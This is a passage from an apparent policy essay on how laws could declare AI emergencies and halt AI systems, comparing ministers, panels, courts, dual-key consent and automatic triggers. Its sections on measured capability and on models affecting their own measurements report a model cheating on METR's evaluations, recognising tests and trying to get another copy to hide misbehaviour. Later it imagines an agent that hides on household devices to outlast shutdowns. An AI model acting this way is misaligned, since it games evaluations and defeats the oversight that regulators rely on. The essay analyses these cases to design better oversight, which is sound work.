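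President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on air at 10:28 p.m. He accused the Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, of paralysing the government with impeachments and budget cuts. About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly building, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. More than 200 soldiers arrived by helicopter around midnight and broke in through second-floor windows at about 12:45. At 1:01 a.m., all 190 members present voted to lift martial law, which required 151 votes out of 300. The soldiers began to leave soon afterwards. Yoon gave way at 4:27, and the cabinet formally ended martial law at 4:30.

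A check before the declaration had already failed. The cabinet must deliberate on martial law, but its consent isn't required, and Won reports that it spent about five minutes on it. According to the translated ruling in The Korea Herald's *SPECIAL NOTE*, the Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had briefly explained his purpose without letting ministers give their opinions, and it didn't accept this as deliberation.

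The later check worked because the people who held it didn't depend on the president. Yoon couldn't legally dissolve the Assembly. If his party had held the majority, the result might have been different. Four days later, most of the party's members walked out of the first vote to impeach him, although their leader had been on the army's arrest list. A second vote passed a week later, and in April 2025 the court unanimously removed him from office.

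The Assembly took only two and a half hours to vote to lift martial law, but it almost failed to do so. The court found that Yoon had ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag the members out. It credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. If the police had kept another forty members outside, the vote would have failed and martial law would have stayed in force.

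In South Korea, an emergency continues until parliament votes against it, so a president gains by keeping parliament from meeting. Under Ackerman's plan, an emergency lapses unless parliament votes for it, so a president who blocked it from meeting would lose his powers within two weeks. But a real attack might also keep members away, and Ackerman accepts that a constitution needs special arrangements for that.

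South Korean legislators also had an easy question to answer, since anyone could see that the country wasn't at war. If the president had claimed that an AI agent had escaped into the power grid, they would have had little evidence at one in the morning besides his word.

### Which pairs would work for AI

A government and a developer shouldn't be paired as decision-makers, even though their interests are opposed, because the developer shouldn't have a veto over stopping its own system. In the earlier example, the government declares an emergency at a probability of 5% and the developer at 50%. If both see the same evidence and both must consent, no emergency is declared until the probability reaches 50%, so the developer in effect decides alone.

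The developer's consent is more useful when the system restarts. If the developer and the government both had to agree before a halted model ran again, either could keep it off, and a developer that knew about an unrepaired fault could say so. The June 2026 episode ended roughly this way, with Anthropic fixing the safeguard before the government lifted its restrictions. But a government could abuse the same rule by withholding its agreement indefinitely, so the developer would need a deadline for the government's decision and a court to appeal to.

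Two ministries are a poor pair of decision-makers because they answer to the same head of government and would probably read the same intelligence report. The second might usefully notice that the first had misread a log, but it would rarely refuse to declare an emergency that the president wanted. It could still block a necessary stop for reasons of its own, especially if its job is to help the AI industry grow. Agencies such as the FDIC and the Federal Reserve are more independent of each other than two ministries are, but even they had consulted each other before voting.

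A regulator and an outside evaluator are a better choice because they have different employers and skills, provided that the regulator doesn't pick or pay the evaluator. But both may depend on the developer's logs. They could reduce this dependence if the regulator questioned cloud companies and victims while the evaluator read the logs. An evaluator that wants to keep its access to the developer might also block a necessary stop.

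Two states are the pair of decision-makers whose mistakes are most likely to be independent, because they have separate intelligence services and no common superior. But if a dangerous system belongs to a company in one of them, that state loses by stopping it and its rival may gain. The home state could block a shutdown if both had to agree, and the rival could impose one if either could act alone. A more practical rule would let each state halt any system running on its own territory and require the other's consent only for acting on computers abroad. The system might then keep running in one of the two countries, which could make the stop useless.

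A statute can also make a second decision-maker less likely to block action in a real emergency by giving them a narrower question. An evaluator could refuse consent only if the minister's evidence is clearly wrong, rather than deciding afresh whether there is an emergency. Suppose this catches half of the minister's false alarms and wrongly blocks 2% of the real emergencies she has recognised. False alarms fall from 10% to 5%, and missed emergencies rise only from 10% to 11.8%. Average harm then falls from 1.4 units to about 1.0 if one case in twenty is real, but rises slightly, from 3.4 to about 3.5, if three in ten are real.

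A narrow question is also quicker to answer, so the law could give the evaluator a few hours to respond and treat silence as consent. That period should start only when the evaluator receives the minister's evidence, so that the minister gains nothing by sending it late.

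## Automatic technical indicators

Even an evaluator who must answer within a few hours may be too slow for an AI agent that acts in seconds. An automatic indicator removes the wait because nobody has to decide anything when the measured quantity crosses its threshold.

Every automatic trigger links a quantity, a sensor, a threshold and a consequence. In an office kitchen, the quantity is smoke, the sensor is a detector on the ceiling, the threshold is the smoke density the manufacturer chose, and the consequence is a siren. Automatic triggers still involve human judgement, because somebody sets the threshold, somebody produces the reading, and somebody can suspend the rule, for example by taking out the detector's battery. The prospect of private gain or loss from declaring an emergency can't influence a rule that is already running, but it can influence anyone who does one of those three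 jobs.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

American exchanges halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each of the two 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms, describes the steps in a market-wide trading halt. A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, computes the index every second. A shared data system compares each value with the thresholds and sends a message if the index has crossed one, and the exchanges then halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. In March 2020 one step was still manual. Staff at CME, which runs the market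 in index futures, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

The index crossed the 7% threshold four times that month, as the pandemic spread.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
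| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March trading halted one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had completed an opening auction. No official could have weighed the evidence and signed an order in that time. The halts also ended without anyone having to determine that the danger had passed. The exchanges began reopening after 15 minutes, and on all four days every share in the index was trading again within another 15 minutes.

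It is less clear whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs in the data that the market had stopped working. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that it would probably have been fine without the halts. Panic and a sensible reaction to a pandemic can make the index fall by the same amount, so Chen would have regulators also look for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

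The exchanges have had to reset their thresholds repeatedly. In 1988 they chose falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones average, which then meant 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points by October 1997, but that month a fall of only 4.54% stopped trading, and a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission found little sign of a shortage of buyers. In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without reaching the 10% threshold, and two years later the exchanges adopted the present figures.

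The people who set the price thresholds had decades of daily prices to study, but in their own view they set the thresholds too high twice and too low once. Lawmakers choosing a threshold for AI emergencies would have almost no history to use.

### Whether traders rush as a threshold nears

A threshold can change the behaviour that triggers it. Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their selling pushes the market towards the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

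*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how the prospect of a trading halt affects share prices. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, which is risky when bad news is arriving quickly. Fewer people want to be holding shares when trading stops, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers, and this pressure grows as the halt gets closer. The paper also examines trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold for a halt, price swings and trading volume increased, and the swings grew faster the closer it came.

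Other evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. WFE, the exchanges' international industry group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and stopped short of 13% on 16 March. These near misses are weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely, not certain. The futures data aren't decisive either, since a market that has already fallen 5% is usually turbulent whether or not a halt is near.

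The magnet effect is easier to believe in for China, which introduced a tighter rule on 1 January 2016. According to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The breaker shut the market on Monday 4 January, the first trading day, and again on Thursday, about half an hour into the session. DW reported that trading on Thursday had resumed for only one minute after the first halt when the index's move reached 7%. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said that it had made prices more volatile.

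The same rule would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer, so testing it on recent prices could have shown that it was too tight. The two thresholds were also close together, which gave investors good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their own daily price ceilings. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold once the market index came within 3% of the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The breaker was probably not the only cause of the crash, because a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire that week.

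AI developers could react to thresholds too. A developer could end a training run just below a limit on computing power, or release a model shortly before a compulsory test was due.

### Pandemic bonds

Circuit breakers have mostly raised worries about false alarms. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had the opposite problem.

After the Ebola crisis of 2014, the bank created a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an epidemic. As the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) explains, the fund had two parts. A committee could approve grants from the cash window at its own discretion. The insurance window relied on bonds and similar contracts whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met preset conditions. For a coronavirus, these included:

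- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases, with more than 20% of them confirmed
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank loans
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide

AIR reported on 17 April 2020 that COVID-19 had met all of them. Ten days later the fund's committee divided $195.84 million, the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

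The formula's conditions were met eleven weeks after the WHO's director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. Much of that delay came from the 12-week minimum, and the growth test added more because AIR needed two weeks of data for each calculation. But the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the insurance paid out, so the delay was less serious for them than it looks from the dates.

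The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance paid nothing. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, a payout required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country. Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told the journalist Karin Strohecker that the bonds covered only outbreaks that crossed borders. The rule worked correctly on those terms, but it didn't help with an epidemic that health workers had largely kept inside one country. The cash window, where people could use their judgement, provided $50 million for the outbreak.

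Waiting for a high count can be expensive. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that.

The bank chose the conditions with the WHO's help, using historical data, but it also had to sell the bonds. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas of Harvard, who wrote that the bank could attract investors only by making a payout less likely. The investors had no say over whether an emergency existed in April 2020, but their interests had already influenced the definition. An AI developer that helps draft a shutdown threshold would be in a similar position.

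### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

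A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, which leaves little to dispute except what to count, such as whether to include abandoned runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates compute thresholds as technically ready to use, but says capability thresholds will probably need significant further work.

A developer whose model crosses the line doesn't have to stop anything, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, and otherwise takes on extra duties such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. The figure is useful for choosing which models to watch, but it can't signal an emergency, because it doesn't change when a model's agents attack a hospital. The threshold can also go out of date, as the Dow thresholds did, because better training methods produce the same abilities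 with less computing. The Act therefore lets the Commission change it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives compute another role. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code asks developers to set points at which they will run additional, lighter tests. Developers can define these points by training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access.

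### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly than counting operations. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework by two Chinese organisations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, that sets a yellow line and a red line for abilities such as cyberattack. A model near the yellow line gets stronger safeguards and more oversight. If it crosses the red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks is a similar threshold.

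These thresholds are reliable only if the test is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it.

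| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a law stopped the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol could be released under METR's usual rule but not under the other two. The usual rule makes sense if the law is meant to cover honest work, but someone worried about agents that break into computers might reasonably treat a successful exploit as evidence of ability. The law would have to specify how to score cheating, and its drafters would struggle to foresee every form of it.

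METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to assess a model, but it depends on expert judgment, which an automatic trigger is supposed to avoid. OpenAI also had a contractual right to approve the published report, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

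### Models that affect their own measurements

AI models can behave differently when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability that would take it over a threshold, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

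METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, because that suggested OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. It might be more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of incidents could therefore mean that models have become safer or better at hiding misbehaviour, and a rule based only on the count would treat both as improvements.

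This is less of a problem for a sensor the model can't reach. For example, a cloud provider's record of the computers an agent rents doesn't depend on what the agent reports, as long as the agent can't alter the record.

### Damage and behaviour

An indicator based on damage, like the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million, measures what the public cares about most. But like the death counts in the pandemic bonds, it can only be triggered after the harm has happened. Officials can often count deaths within days, but a reliable estimate of economic loss may take weeks, and the developer can still argue that something else caused the loss.

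Behaviour gives a much faster signal. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to connect only to approved internet addresses, and all its traffic passes through a gateway, a separate computer that checks each request. If the agent tries any other address, the gateway can record and block the attempt within a second. The developer can hardly deny the attempt, but it may have an innocent explanation, such as an engineer forgetting to add a new supplier's address to the list.

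Legislation has begun to include behavioural indicators, but they usually trigger only a report. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill by Nathaniel Moran, covers models that evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems, as well as near misses that avoided serious harm only by luck. The developer would make the first judgement, because its seven days to report an event would start when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the event has happened.

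The bill also excludes behaviour that appears only in a test meant to provoke it. This exclusion is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because it applies only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly if it were. Somebody has to judge the second condition. A sensor also can't easily detect whether a model is attempting to evade oversight, because that depends partly on the model's aims. For an automatic trigger, lawmakers would need a plainer event, such as a connection to an address that isn't on the list.

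| Indicator | When the reading is available | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Which computing to count |
| Measured capability | After days or weeks of testing | How to score cheating, and whether the model held back |
| Damage | After the harm, and often weeks later for money | The total, and whether AI caused it |
| Unauthorised network access | Within seconds | Whether the access was really unauthorised |

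### How often an alarm is right

If real emergencies are rare enough, most of the alarms raised by even a very accurate monitoring system will be false. Suppose a monitoring system checks one AI system every day and raises the alarm on 95% of days with a real emergency (its sensitivity) and on 0.1% of days without one (its false-positive rate).

If one day in 1,000 brings a real emergency, then 100,000 days include 100 emergencies, and the alarm detects 95 of them. It also goes off on about 100 of the 99,900 harmless days, so about 49% of its alerts (95 of 195) are for real emergencies.

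If only one day in 10,000 brings an emergency, the same period includes ten emergencies, and the alarm catches 9.5 of them on average. It still produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. To get back to 49%, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate by 90%.

Nobody knows how often real AI emergencies happen, so it is unclear which of these calculations is closer to the truth. The alarm's sensitivity is also hard to measure. Engineers can estimate its false-positive rate by running it on thousands of days of ordinary records, but to estimate its sensitivity they would need dozens of emergencies. They would have to stage most of them, and the models involved may recognise that the emergencies are staged.

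False alarms also increase with the number of systems monitored. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per system per day, a regulator that monitored 1,000 systems would get about one false alarm a day, and its staff might soon start ignoring alarms.

Requiring two sensors to agree can make an alarm much more reliable. Suppose the consequence follows only if two equally good sensors both raise the alarm, and their errors are unrelated. With one emergency in 10,000 days, the combined alarm would be right about 99% of the times it sounded, and the share of emergencies missed would rise only from 5% to about 10%. Much of this benefit disappears if a single cause can produce errors in both sensors, such as a maintenance job that both register as an attack.

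### What an automatic trigger can safely do

An alarm that is right 9% of the time may be good enough for one measure but far too unreliable for another. In the earlier invented example, a needless thirty-day shutdown does 10 units of harm and a missed emergency does 90, so a shutdown is justified only if the chance of a real emergency is above 10%. This alarm falls just short. If the harm grows steadily with the length of the shutdown, however, a needless one-hour pause does only about 0.014 units, and a chance of about 0.015% is enough to justify it. The pause is useful only if somebody on duty uses the hour to find out what happened.

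Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction. He recommends automatic breakers for accidental loss of control, because separating the interacting systems stops the problem. He says these breakers should be quick to reset. Against a system that is actively resisting control, he prefers increasingly severe steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic steps, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. He would make one exception, allowing a breaker with an extreme threshold for emergencies that leave people unable to carry out a shutdown themselves.

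Behaviour indicators can safely block a connection, suspend an agent's passwords or pause one group of agents for an hour. They can also preserve the logs and immediately alert the regulator and an independent evaluator, which does little harm even when the alarm is false. Hospitals and other users whom a pause would harm within minutes need a backup first, or an exemption.

Slower indicators suit slower measures. Crossing a compute threshold can trigger a duty to register and test a model. A capability score can trigger more testing or a short delay before release, when no customers depend on the model yet. A damage total can trigger an investigation or, as with the pandemic bonds, a payment to the victims. None of these indicators is reliable enough to justify keeping a widely used model switched off for weeks unless someone examines the evidence.

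Like a stock-market halt, a short pause should end automatically unless an authorised person extends it. If the cause is still there, the alarm will probably go off again. After two or three pauses in a day, the law could require a person to decide what to do next.

The law must also settle who can turn the alarm off. It was good that China's regulator could suspend its breaker, because the rule was doing harm, but a developer with the same power could disable its own alarm during a real emergency. Gruetzemacher proposes that the system should disconnect by default if the breaker stops working properly. This would discourage a developer from tampering with the sensor, but it would also give an attacker another way to shut the system down. A rival could also trip the alarm on purpose, for example by paying for an account and telling an agent to contact a forbidden address. Pausing only that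 account's agents would give the rival little reason to do this.

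## One incident run through the four designs and a combination

An automatic pause gives officials an hour before somebody has to decide what to do next. The incident in this section and all its numbers are invented.

On a Monday morning, at hour 0, a hosting company reports that about 300 programs are breaking into its customers' servers. The programs carry identification codes that an AI developer issues to its customers' agents, and all the codes belong to one customer, a logistics firm. The developer disputes the report, saying that the firm's agents are idle and that somebody must have copied the codes.

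If the emergency is real, nobody told the agents to break in, and the firm can't stop them. If it isn't, criminals are running a freely available model on their own computers and using the codes as a disguise, so switching off the developer's model would not stop them.

| Hour | New evidence | Probability of a real emergency | Reports that still look this bad, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hosting company's records | 8% | 100 |
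| 6 | A second hosting company reports the same methods | 20% | 40 |
| 24 | The codes of eleven more customers turn up in break-ins | 40% | 20 |
| 72 | The developer's logs show that the firm's agents were active after all | 80% | 10 |

The last column assumes that every real emergency gets worse in this way. Of 100 reports like the first one, 8 are real. If those 8 are 20% of the reports that look this bad at hour 6, there are 40 such reports, and 32 of them are false. By hour 72, only two false reports are left.

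As in the earlier examples, a missed emergency does 90 units of harm and a needless thirty-day shutdown does 10. Suppose the 90 units build up steadily over 72 hours, after which the developer itself stops the model. Suppose too that a shutdown ends the harm at once, and that a needless one lasts thirty days unless the law ends it sooner.

### The same incident under each design

A self-judging minister who acts when the probability of an emergency is above 5%, like the eager government in the earlier model, shuts the AI down at hour 0 based on the hosting company's report. She prevents all the harm if the emergency is real, but she would do the same for all 100 reports, and 92 of those shutdowns would be needless. A developer that judges its own emergency waits until the probability passes 50%, at hour 72. It makes only two needless shutdowns, but every real emergency does its full 90 units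 of harm.

Under independent certification, the minister can't act until a panel of engineers reports at hour 24. If the panel may say yes only when it thinks an emergency is more likely than not, it must say no to a 40% chance, and the minister has to wait until hour 72. If a 10% chance is enough, the panel says yes and she can act then. With this lower standard, 12 shutdowns are needless and each real emergency does 30 units of harm before the shutdown. A certifier therefore needs a stated standard of proof as well as a narrow factual question.

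With judicial review, the minister again acts at hour 0, and the developer sues. A judge as quick as Judge Lin was in the Anthropic case would give an interim ruling on day 17. If, optimistically, the judge ended every needless shutdown and no others, each needless shutdown would do 5.7 units of harm instead of 10. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic proposed a plan to Newsom that would require the state to ask a court first. A judge on call might rule by hour 24, but would face the same question as the panel about the standard of proof.

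With a dual-key trigger, the minister needs the consent of an independent regulator, who agrees only if the probability of a real emergency is above 10%. The regulator refuses at hour 0 and agrees at hour 6. By then a real emergency has done 7.5 units of harm. Thirty-two of the 40 shutdowns are needless.

An automatic indicator pauses agents for an hour when their codes appear in a break-in. Suppose suspending the 300 agents prevents half the harm, because others have already joined in. The pause then prevents about 0.6 units of harm. The agents resume after the hour unless somebody extends the pause.

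| Design | First action | Needless shutdowns per 100 reports | Harm done in each real emergency | Dependence on the developer's evidence | Ease of capture | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister alone | Hour 0 | 92 | 0 | Low, because she acts without it | Her own interest already decides | Order stands until she lifts it |
| Developer alone | Hour 72 | 2 | 90 | Complete | Its own interest already decides | Model keeps running |
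| Certifying panel | Hour 24 | 12 | 30 | High | Moderate, since experts may want work from developers | No finding, no order |
| Court review | Hour 0 | 92, but shorter | 0 | High once the case starts | Low | Order stands until the ruling |
| Dual key | Hour 6 | 32 | 7.5 | Moderate | Low if the two have different superiors | No consent, no order |
| Indicator | Seconds | 92 one-hour pauses, then 2 shutdowns by the developer | About 89 | Low if the hosting company runs the sensor | Low in use, higher when officials set the rule | Pause ends after an hour |

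Over 100 reports, the total harm is 360 units with the panel, 380 with the dual key, about 520 with court review, about 735 with the indicator, 740 with the developer and 920 with the minister. The minister does worst because 92 of the 100 reports are false. If half of the first reports were real, she would do much better.

### A sequence that joins them

The designs work at different speeds, so a statute could use them one after another:

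1. At hour 0 the indicator pauses the 300 agents for an hour. The developer, the hosting company and the cloud providers must preserve their records, and the minister, the regulator and the panel receive notice.
2. Within that hour, the minister may act alone to keep those agents suspended for up to three days. If she does nothing, she must give written reasons by hour 24.
3. She needs the regulator's consent to shut down the whole model. In this incident she gets it at hour 6.
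4. The panel reports by hour 72 on how likely the emergency is. The wider order lapses then unless the panel puts the probability above 50%, a higher standard because everyone has had time to gather evidence.
5. A judge rules by day 14, and the order lapses that day unless the judge upholds it.
6. Each renewal lasts another 14 days and requires new evidence, the regulator's consent and a fresh report from the panel, which a judge can review.

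The developer has little reason to object to the second step. It claims that the agents are idle, so suspending them should barely affect the logistics firm. If the developer fights the order anyway, the minister has some reason to doubt that claim.

Of the 32 needless shutdowns, 30 end by hour 72 and do about 1 unit of harm each. The other two might last the full thirty days. The early suspension halves the harm that a real emergency does before hour 6, to 3.75 units. Over 100 reports, the total harm is about 80 units (30 from the shorter needless shutdowns, 20 from the two longer ones and 30 from real emergencies), compared with 380 for the dual key alone.

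Most of that improvement comes from the lapse at hour 72. With the same lapse rule, the dual key and the minister acting alone at hour 0 would each do about 110 units of harm. If the harm from a shutdown grows steadily, how soon a mistaken order ends matters much more than who declares the emergency.

The second decision-maker matters more if a shutdown hurts people immediately. If half of the 10 units of harm fall on the first day, while hospitals switch to their backups, the minister acting alone would cause about 500 units of harm even with the lapse rule. The full sequence would cause about 210.

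Letting the minister act alone works better than the sequence in a very fast emergency. If the agents did all their damage in the first six hours, and suspending the 300 prevented none of it, the sequence would result in about 770 units of harm. With the minister acting alone under the lapse rule, the total would still be about 110, provided the harm from a needless shutdown grew steadily.

### How the published proposals compare

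Perez proposes an emergency order much like the later steps of this sequence. The agency that oversees an AI system could order a halt to specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The agency would give reasons for each order and limit the disruption to other users. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The agency would also set the conditions for restarting the system and specify who may certify that they have been met. Anyone affected could get prompt review. Perez relies on expiry and review instead of a second decision-maker, and in the example expiry provides most of the benefit.

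Perez pays more attention to who receives the order. Suppose the developer stops its model at hour 6. The programs that run the agents are still on other companies' servers and can still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Perez identifies six places to halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the agent at only one of these doesn't guarantee a complete stop. He would therefore let the agency give orders directly to computing providers, to model-hosting services and to the gateways that carry an agent's requests.

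Perez would also require a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company whose help a stop would need. He cites the Conficker computer worm of 2008, which a voluntary coalition of companies and internet bodies tried to contain. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Companies would also have to verify that a stop command was genuine and that its sender had the authority to give it, or an impostor could use one to take over a system. The combined sequence needs both rules, because an order to the developer alone may leave the break-ins running.

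Perez's proposals for deployers, the businesses that use a model in their own work, address missed alarms. For serious incidents involving high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act makes a deployer inform the provider before the authorities, so here the logistics firm would have to go first to the company that denies everything. Perez would have it report to both at the same time. If a deployer gave credible evidence that a system might need stopping, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The minister's duty to explain inaction by hour 24 follows the same idea.

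Korea's existing law shows why a statute should name one person to act. According to Perez, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. That trigger doesn't depend on the developer's judgement, which is rare among the laws he surveyed. But at hour 0 a dozen agency heads could require a shutdown, and none would be responsible for doing so.

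California's report would give the developer the first chance to contain the system, and Al Bayan notes that it treats a full shutdown as a last resort. Here the developer denies that the agents are its customer's, so it neither refuses to help nor admits that it has lost control. Officials could test the denial by asking the developer to suspend the 300 agents, and a refusal would probably satisfy the condition that the developer has failed to act. The larger difference from the combined sequence is that an order under California's plan stays in force until somebody decides to end it, rather than lapsing unless somebody decides to continue it.

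*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces that the state also wants the authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Officials would rarely have to impose such a cap within six hours, so they could get the panel's report and a judge's approval first.

Under Gruetzemacher's proposal, more senior officials would have to authorise more severe steps. He would use a measure only when the incident's damage is of roughly the same order as the damage the measure would cause, a rule that resembles the earlier threshold model.

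He disagrees about expiry when the system is working against its operators, and would keep his measures in place until the threat is gone. He imagines an agent that hides pieces of itself on household devices, and a program that monitors the news and reassembles the agent when the authorities relax. Such an agent could learn from a published expiry date how long to wait.

The sequence can partly meet this objection. The wider order could lapse so that ordinary users get the model back, while the suspect agents stay off until the panel has checked the repair. The model could restart in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", which allows diagnosis before normal operation. But if the model itself is suspect, the whole model has to stay off. The government would have to justify the order again every two weeks, which seems a small burden if the evidence is that alarming. Gruetzemacher leaves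 detection and verification outside his framework, so the framework doesn't settle who would decide that the threat had gone.

### Where the sequence can fail

A minister could avoid asking the regulator for consent by issuing a new three-day suspension each time the last one lapsed. Ten in a row would last a month. Hindenburg did much the same in 1930 when he reissued measures that had been revoked. The law should therefore limit the total number of days the minister can suspend the same agents on her own authority, perhaps to six in any sixty. After that, she could still suspend a dangerous agent that came back, but only with the regulator's consent. She might also present old facts as a new incident, so the regulator should decide whether the incident is new.

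The panel might stall because the developer is slow to hand over its logs, or because its members are afraid of being wrong. If the wider order ended whenever the panel failed to report, the panel could let a dangerous model be switched back on without defending the decision. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict gives the panel less excuse for not reporting, since engineers who haven't seen every log can still say "about 40%" and explain what is missing. If no report arrived, the order could continue for two more days while a standby panel took over.

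A short stop can't undo what the agents did before it, such as placing orders or changing records. Cutting the power could corrupt the logs that the panel needs, so preserving evidence comes first in the sequence. A mistaken shutdown also does harm that the order's expiry won't repair. The hospital postponed a patient's operation on Monday, and some of the developer's customers may have left for good by the time the order lapses on Thursday. Lawmakers can reduce this harm by exempting hospitals in advance and compensating users.

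The sequence also creates a regress. The panel checks the minister, so somebody should check the panel, and somebody else should check that body. Perez leaves open how the public would oversee the independent evaluators he wants. The same problem affects proposals for processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. These reverse the usual default, but as Perez points out, their value depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

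Nobody checks the last checker in a chain, but the minister, the panel and the judge can also check one another. The minister wouldn't appoint the panel, the panel couldn't start a shutdown, and the judge would review both but couldn't issue an order. This protects better against one dishonest body than against a shared mistake, because all three may rely on the same logs.

Outcomes provide another check on the panel. If it gives each of forty reports a 20% chance of being a real emergency, about eight should prove real. If only two do, the panel is probably exaggerating, because accurate estimates would lead to two or fewer real emergencies less than 1% of the time. But a country with four such reports a year would need ten years to collect forty. Somebody would also have to decide which reports had been real emergencies, though with far more evidence than the minister had at hour 0.
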